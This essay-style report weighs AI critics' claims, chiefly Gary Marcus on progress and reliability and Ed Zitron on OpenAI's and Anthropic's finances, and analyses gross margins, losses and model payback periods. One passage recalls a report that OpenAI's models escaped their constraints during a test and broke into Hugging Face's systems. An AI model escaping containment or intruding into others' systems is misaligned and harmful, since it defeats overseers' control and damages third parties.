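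*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that in the same month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Marcus might see this as partial support for his view, since a neural network working with a symbolic checker is close to the hybrid he had asked for. But he had expected progress to require starting over, and it came from the companies he was criticizing.

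Both the proof and METR's headline result involve work that a computer can check, which is also where reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI, a research group, looked for acceleration across several measures and found it mainly in programming and mathematics. Models did worse when METR gave them tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

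Progress in checkable work may be speeding up. METR estimated in early November that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and the published version of its study was heavily redacted. Contrary to Marcus's technical forecast, then, AI progress has not slowed where it can be measured well, though the evidence is thin for work that depends on judgment.

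### What is left of the reliability objection

Marcus's complaint about silly mistakes has held up better than his forecast. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 questions that people find easy. They built it from questions that some AI model had already gotten wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, those five averaged 86 percent. Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with errors that fall at random, will get five tries in a row right only 86 percent of the time.

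Kelly and colleagues traced 73 percent of the wrong answers to visual perception. Marcus had noticed the same weakness in GPT-5. He thought it handled several of his questions well and "fell apart altogether" only when he tried images.

For a business, small error rates matter because jobs have many steps. A model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time will finish a twenty-step job without a mistake only about 54 percent of the time. Models can check and redo their work, which is partly why they can complete long tasks, but when there is no clear right answer, a person still has to read the result. In 2026, Doctorow's hospital still has the problem of paying for both the AI and the radiologist who checks it, although the AI makes far fewer mistakes than it did when he wrote.

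### AI companies as airlines

In the Financial Times in June 2026, Marcus compared AI companies to airlines because both have small margins, intense competition and high expenses, and depend on equipment made by other companies. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) adds some support from the news. Microsoft was considering using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in one of its products, as a cheaper alternative to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Security researchers said that a model from Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, had matched American models at finding security bugs, though the American models were still better at other tasks.

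An idle chip is like an empty airline seat, because its owner can't store today's computing and sell it tomorrow. An airline gains from selling empty seats at almost any price, because the plane will fly anyway. If its competitors also have empty seats, fares fall toward the small cost of carrying one more passenger, and nobody earns enough to pay for the planes. Computing prices can fall the same way when data centers have spare capacity, but they can stay high while customers want more computing than the data centers can supply.

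Unlike flights on the same route, AI models also differ in what they can do, so a company with a better model can charge more until its competitors catch up. Whether Marcus is right about profits depends largely on how long such leads last. If they last a few months, the leader must keep paying for new models to hold on to its customers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell expressed a similar worry in 2025, when he told Live Science that many experts saw a bubble, particularly when companies were giving away "reasonably high-performance models" for free.

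One part of Marcus's economic forecast has already failed. He wrote in 2024 that price wars would keep revenue low, and in August 2025 he roughly estimated the industry's revenue at $25 billion a year. Tunguz now puts AI revenue at about $150 billion. The two figures may not cover the same products, but that is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. High revenue doesn't rule out the airline comparison, however, because airlines also have high revenue.

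### Can AI be dangerous and overvalued?

In September 2026 Tangermann wrote two articles that treat AI as very powerful. On 9 September he covered the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier that year, hoping Anthropic would be more careful. Coxon said that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that things could be "out of control" by the end of 2027. In *Anthropic Was Meant to Be the More Responsible AI Lab*, Tangermann (2026) reports Coxon's warnings without skepticism. He opens by saying, in his own voice, that researchers are "watching in terror", and recalls that OpenAI's models had escaped their constraints during a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

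Five days later he wrote about President Trump, who had rejected calls from Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk for a slowdown. Trump argued that the United States was leading China and should stay ahead. *Trump's Uninformed Blundering About the AI Slowdown Could Literally Threaten Humankind's Future* (Tangermann, 2026) calls one of Trump's posts "deranged" and plainly sides with the people who want to slow down. The following week Tangermann warned that a slowdown might bring down the economy, which is consistent with supporting one, since a precaution can be worth taking even if it harms the economy.

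A person can also consistently fear a technology and doubt its finances. Suppose investors value an AI company at $200 billion because they expect it to earn $10 billion a year. Its product saves customers $50 billion a year, but competitors soon offer something just as good, so the company earns only $2 billion a year. At the same price-to-earnings ratio of 20, it is now worth $40 billion. The investors have lost 80 percent of their money, even though the technology did everything its makers promised. Similarly, a model that can break into other companies' computers is a threat even if nobody pays to use it.

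People who have considered both questions disagree about how the answers fit together. Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and a prominent voice on its dangers, also thinks progress could hit a wall and cause a financial crash. In *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* (2026), the investor Roger McNamee dismisses the existential risks as hype but considers the bubble real. Marcus expects AI to cause deaths and wants more regulation, according to Moriarty (2026) in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. But he rejects Coxon's fear that humanity could be gone within five years.

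Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also argues that such warnings help the companies, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time. That may have been true when the warnings only advertised how powerful the product was. The argument fits less well in September 2026, when the heads of the companies asked for a slowdown and, as Tangermann reported, investors got scared.

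The two positions do conflict in their strongest forms. Coxon expects systems that will soon "revolutionize any field overnight". Someone who believes that can't believe that AI will never be useful enough to pay for its data centers, although the gains might still go to customers, or come too late to repay the lenders. In February 2025 Tangermann wrote that generative AI had created little value. He could have been right then and still have good reason to be frightened 19 months later, but only because the models had improved so much in between.

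## Do AI companies lose money on each customer, as Ed Zitron says?

Better models only help an AI company's finances if customers pay more for them than they cost to run. Ed Zitron, who runs the public relations agency EZPR and writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, according to Scientific American, has long argued that customers don't pay that much. In *How Does OpenAI Survive?*, published in July 2024, he wrote that he was neither an engineer nor an economist, but he thought OpenAI would need record fundraising and a dramatic cut in its costs to last more than two years. OpenAI has lasted longer than that, with a great deal of investors' money.

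AI companies are known to lose money overall, but Zitron makes the stronger claim that they lose money on each customer. Suppose a company spends $100 million developing a product and charges $20 a month for it. If serving each customer costs $12 a month, the company keeps $96 per customer each year. With 500,000 customers it loses $52 million in the first year, but with 2 million it makes $92 million. If serving each customer costs $25 a month instead, the company loses $130 million with 500,000 customers and $220 million with 2 million, so adding customers increases its losses.

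The two cases differ in gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of serving customers, but not research, training or overheads. The margin is 40 percent in the first case and minus 25 percent in the second.

### The subprime AI crisis

In *OpenAI Is A Bad Business*, from October 2024, Zitron argued that a "subprime AI crisis" was developing among software companies. They were building products on OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, and he believed OpenAI was selling that service at a loss. If OpenAI raised its prices to cover its costs, many of those products would become too expensive to run. The term refers to the American subprime mortgage crisis, in which many borrowers had taken out home loans with low introductory rates and couldn't keep up once the rates rose.

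Tangermann mentions the subprime comparison in his July 2025 article on Torsten Slok, but his colleague Joe Wilkins gives Futurism's fuller account in *OpenAI May Be in Major Trouble Financially*. Wilkins compares investors who bet on OpenAI to banks that lent too much, which doesn't fit well with Zitron's worry about customers who depend on a discount. Wilkins also cites OpenAI's loss of about $5 billion in 2024, but a company's overall loss can't show whether it is selling below cost.

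Wilkins's main example was Cursor, a coding tool built on Anthropic's models. Its maker, Anysphere, had raised its prices sharply, which Wilkins blamed on price increases at Anthropic. Zitron thought Anysphere was running out of money, or at least feared it would. In June 2026 SpaceX exercised its right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026). The price rise clearly didn't destroy Cursor, though the deal doesn't prove that it was profitable.

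Customers did start to complain about the cost of AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) said American companies were entering a "sticker shock phase" and cited a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, which found that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. Altman called the concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". But customers can object to a price that earns the seller a healthy profit, so their complaints don't show that anyone was selling below cost. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 percent the next quarter, to $16.8 billion, a figure that Mowshowitz considered disappointing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

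### What OpenAI spent in 2024

Zitron wrote in October 2024 that OpenAI "currently spends $2.35 to make $1". OpenAI expected $3.7 billion in revenue and a $5 billion loss that year, which implies spending of $8.7 billion, or $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. The arithmetic is right, but the $8.7 billion included the cost of training future models. Zitron called the ratio the "cost of revenue" and multiplied it by OpenAI's sales target for 2025, as though training costs would rise in proportion to sales.

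The Information later put OpenAI's 2024 revenue at about $4 billion and the cost of running its models at about $2 billion, or $2.4 billion with hosting. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) calculated for Epoch AI that the $2.4 billion cost left a gross margin of 40 percent. Zitron used the $4 billion and $2 billion figures but still wrote that OpenAI lost money on every paying customer.

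The two revenue figures differ because the $3.7 billion was OpenAI's own forecast and the $4 billion was a later, rounder figure. OpenAI's audited accounts eventually confirmed the $3.7 billion. They also put the direct cost of serving users at $2.65 billion, or 72 cents per dollar of revenue, and total spending at $12.48 billion, or $3.37 per dollar. Zitron had therefore underestimated OpenAI's total spending and overestimated how much of it went on serving customers.

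### The accounts for 2025

Zitron obtained those accounts and the ones for 2025 from a source in June 2026, and published the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times verified them and, according to Gizmodo, seemed less alarmed than he was.

| OpenAI, billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
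| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% |

The $38.53 billion loss Zitron emphasized, nearly eight times the $5.09 billion loss for 2024, is a poor guide to what OpenAI's business cost to run. The company's operating loss was $20.92 billion. It recorded another $41.55 billion loss because of changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants, which can give investors a right to shares. If an investor pays a company $100 for a right to shares that are later worth $300, the company may have to record a $200 loss, even though it has paid out nothing and the loss arose because investors now think more highly of it.

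Including some smaller items, OpenAI's net loss was $60.35 billion. Its accountants assigned $21.82 billion of that to other owners of parts of the business, which left $38.53 billion. The operating loss is more informative, and it grew 2.4 times while revenue grew 3.5 times.

The journalist Garrison Lovely, who had a book about the AI industry coming out, responded within days in Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, pointing out that the gross margin was positive in both years and improving. Zitron had told a podcast in November 2025 that OpenAI's costs were "two or three times" its revenue and that this was "just the inference". Naked Capitalism's *Has Ed Zitron Found the Fatal Flaw with OpenAI* (2025) had called his report on inference costs that month a possible bombshell, if valid. But the accounts show that OpenAI's entire cost of revenue in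 2025 was 57 cents per dollar of revenue. Lovely argued only that OpenAI earned money on its typical customer and so could, in principle, grow out of its losses, not that it was a good business.

According to Obsolete, Zitron now seems to argue that gross margin should account for training costs. That would be an unusual way to calculate it and differs from his claim on the podcast, but the worry about training costs is serious.

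Zitron has made other mistakes that made AI companies look worse. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, by Luu, describes a spreadsheet Zitron used to estimate Anthropic's 2025 revenue. It left out some days, treated two months as one and included a 30 February. Zitron got $3.6 billion and suspected that something was wrong with Anthropic's figures, but the figures added up once the journalist Timothy B. Lee corrected the spreadsheet's errors. These errors don't cast doubt on the OpenAI accounts, which didn't depend on Zitron's own calculations.

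### Free users and heavy users

A gross margin is an average, so a company can have a positive one and still lose money on some customers. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but only 50 million paying subscribers. The Information reported that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on running models for paying users in 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues infer that it spent around $4 billion on everyone else. On those figures, running models for paying users cost roughly 34 cents per dollar of revenue, and OpenAI lost money on its free users.

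Some of Lovely's readers suspected that OpenAI had moved the cost of free users into its marketing budget, which would make the gross margin look better. Sevilla and colleagues also guessed that OpenAI had counted free users as marketing in early 2025. But The Information later reported that OpenAI includes them in its cost of revenue. The accounts offer some support for this, because only $527 million of the $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power, went on sales and marketing. Even if OpenAI had counted all $4 billion as marketing, moving it back to the cost of revenue would still leave a 2025 gross margin of about 12 percent.

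Zitron argued in 2024 that free users were a burden because ChatGPT, unlike Google or Facebook, had no advertising to pay for them. OpenAI has since started selling ads. By August 2026, they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. That would cover about a quarter of what free users cost in 2025.

His point about heavy users is stronger. AI companies measure use in tokens, which are pieces of words. DSHR's Blog (2026), using Zitron's numbers, says that a $200 monthly subscription could buy up to $8,000 worth of tokens from Anthropic or $14,000 worth from OpenAI, at the prices that API customers pay. The research firm SemiAnalysis assumed that these prices were four times what the tokens cost to provide, which the blog finds implausible. Even then, a subscriber who used the full $8,000 would cost Anthropic $2,000 a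 month.

Whether such a plan loses money depends on how many people use it that heavily. Suppose 100 people pay $200 each, and two of them cost the company $2,000 each to serve while the other 98 cost $80 each. The company collects $20,000, spends $11,840 and keeps about 41 percent. If ten are heavy users, it spends $27,200 and loses money. The company can fix this by limiting use or raising prices, although some customers will leave.

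Another of the readers' objections is harder to answer from OpenAI's accounts. Some startups that buy access to AI models sell their own products at a loss. OpenAI can profit from selling to such a startup, but it may lose the customer when the startup's investors stop funding it. This version of the subprime crisis could happen even if OpenAI and Anthropic charge more than their models cost to run.

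### Earning back the cost of a model

Training a model costs the same whether a million or a hundred million people use it, so it isn't part of the cost of serving one more customer. But an AI company has to keep training new models to retain its customers, so each model has to earn back its development cost before another replaces it.

Sevilla and colleagues tested this on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. They estimated that over those four months OpenAI took in about $6 billion from all its products and spent about $4 billion running its models, which left $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that. OpenAI had also spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before the launch. Even without counting salaries and marketing, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn that back at $500 million a month. Google had arguably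 overtaken it within three months.

The audited accounts later showed a higher gross margin than Sevilla and colleagues had assumed, but also more research spending. Correcting for both still gives an estimate of about ten months. The hardest part is deciding which research to charge to GPT-5, since some of it will also help later models. Epoch AI does business with OpenAI and Anthropic, although its conclusion here is unflattering to OpenAI.

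At its 2025 gross margin, OpenAI would have needed about $62 billion in revenue, nearly five times what it had, to pay for that year's research, marketing and administration. Research spending fell from $2.11 per dollar of revenue in 2024 to $1.47 in 2025. But marketing spending grew fivefold, faster than revenue, so OpenAI would have lost $1.7 billion in 2025 even if it had done no research. If it has to keep spending like that to find customers, its gross margin overstates how profitable those customers are.

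The losses continued in 2026. In *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026*, Zitron cites a report that OpenAI lost $1.22 for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter, after adjustments. According to Sacra, the Financial Times reported in September that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in from 2026 to 2030.

Anthropic's finances are much better. At the end of 2025 it earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026 it had $11.6 billion in revenue and $5.6 billion in computing costs, according to prospectus figures reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Sacra notes that these costs cover more than serving customers, so the ratio of revenue to computing costs isn't a gross margin. Covering them is harder than covering the cost of serving customers alone, and Anthropic's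 revenue was more than twice as large. In the third quarter the ratio fell to 1.72, mainly because Anthropic had bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity.

Excluding the cost of employees' shares and some other costs, Anthropic reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion for the first half of the year. Including all operating costs, it lost $1.26 billion over the first nine months, which is small for a company with more than $30 billion in revenue. Its net loss of $104 billion came mostly from the same kind of revaluation that inflated OpenAI's net loss.

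So at least one AI company, Anthropic, has come close to covering the cost of both running its models and developing new ones. But it has to keep doing so on a much larger scale. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing power and equipment, and Anthropic can't cancel about 70 percent of them, even if its customers leave for a better model.
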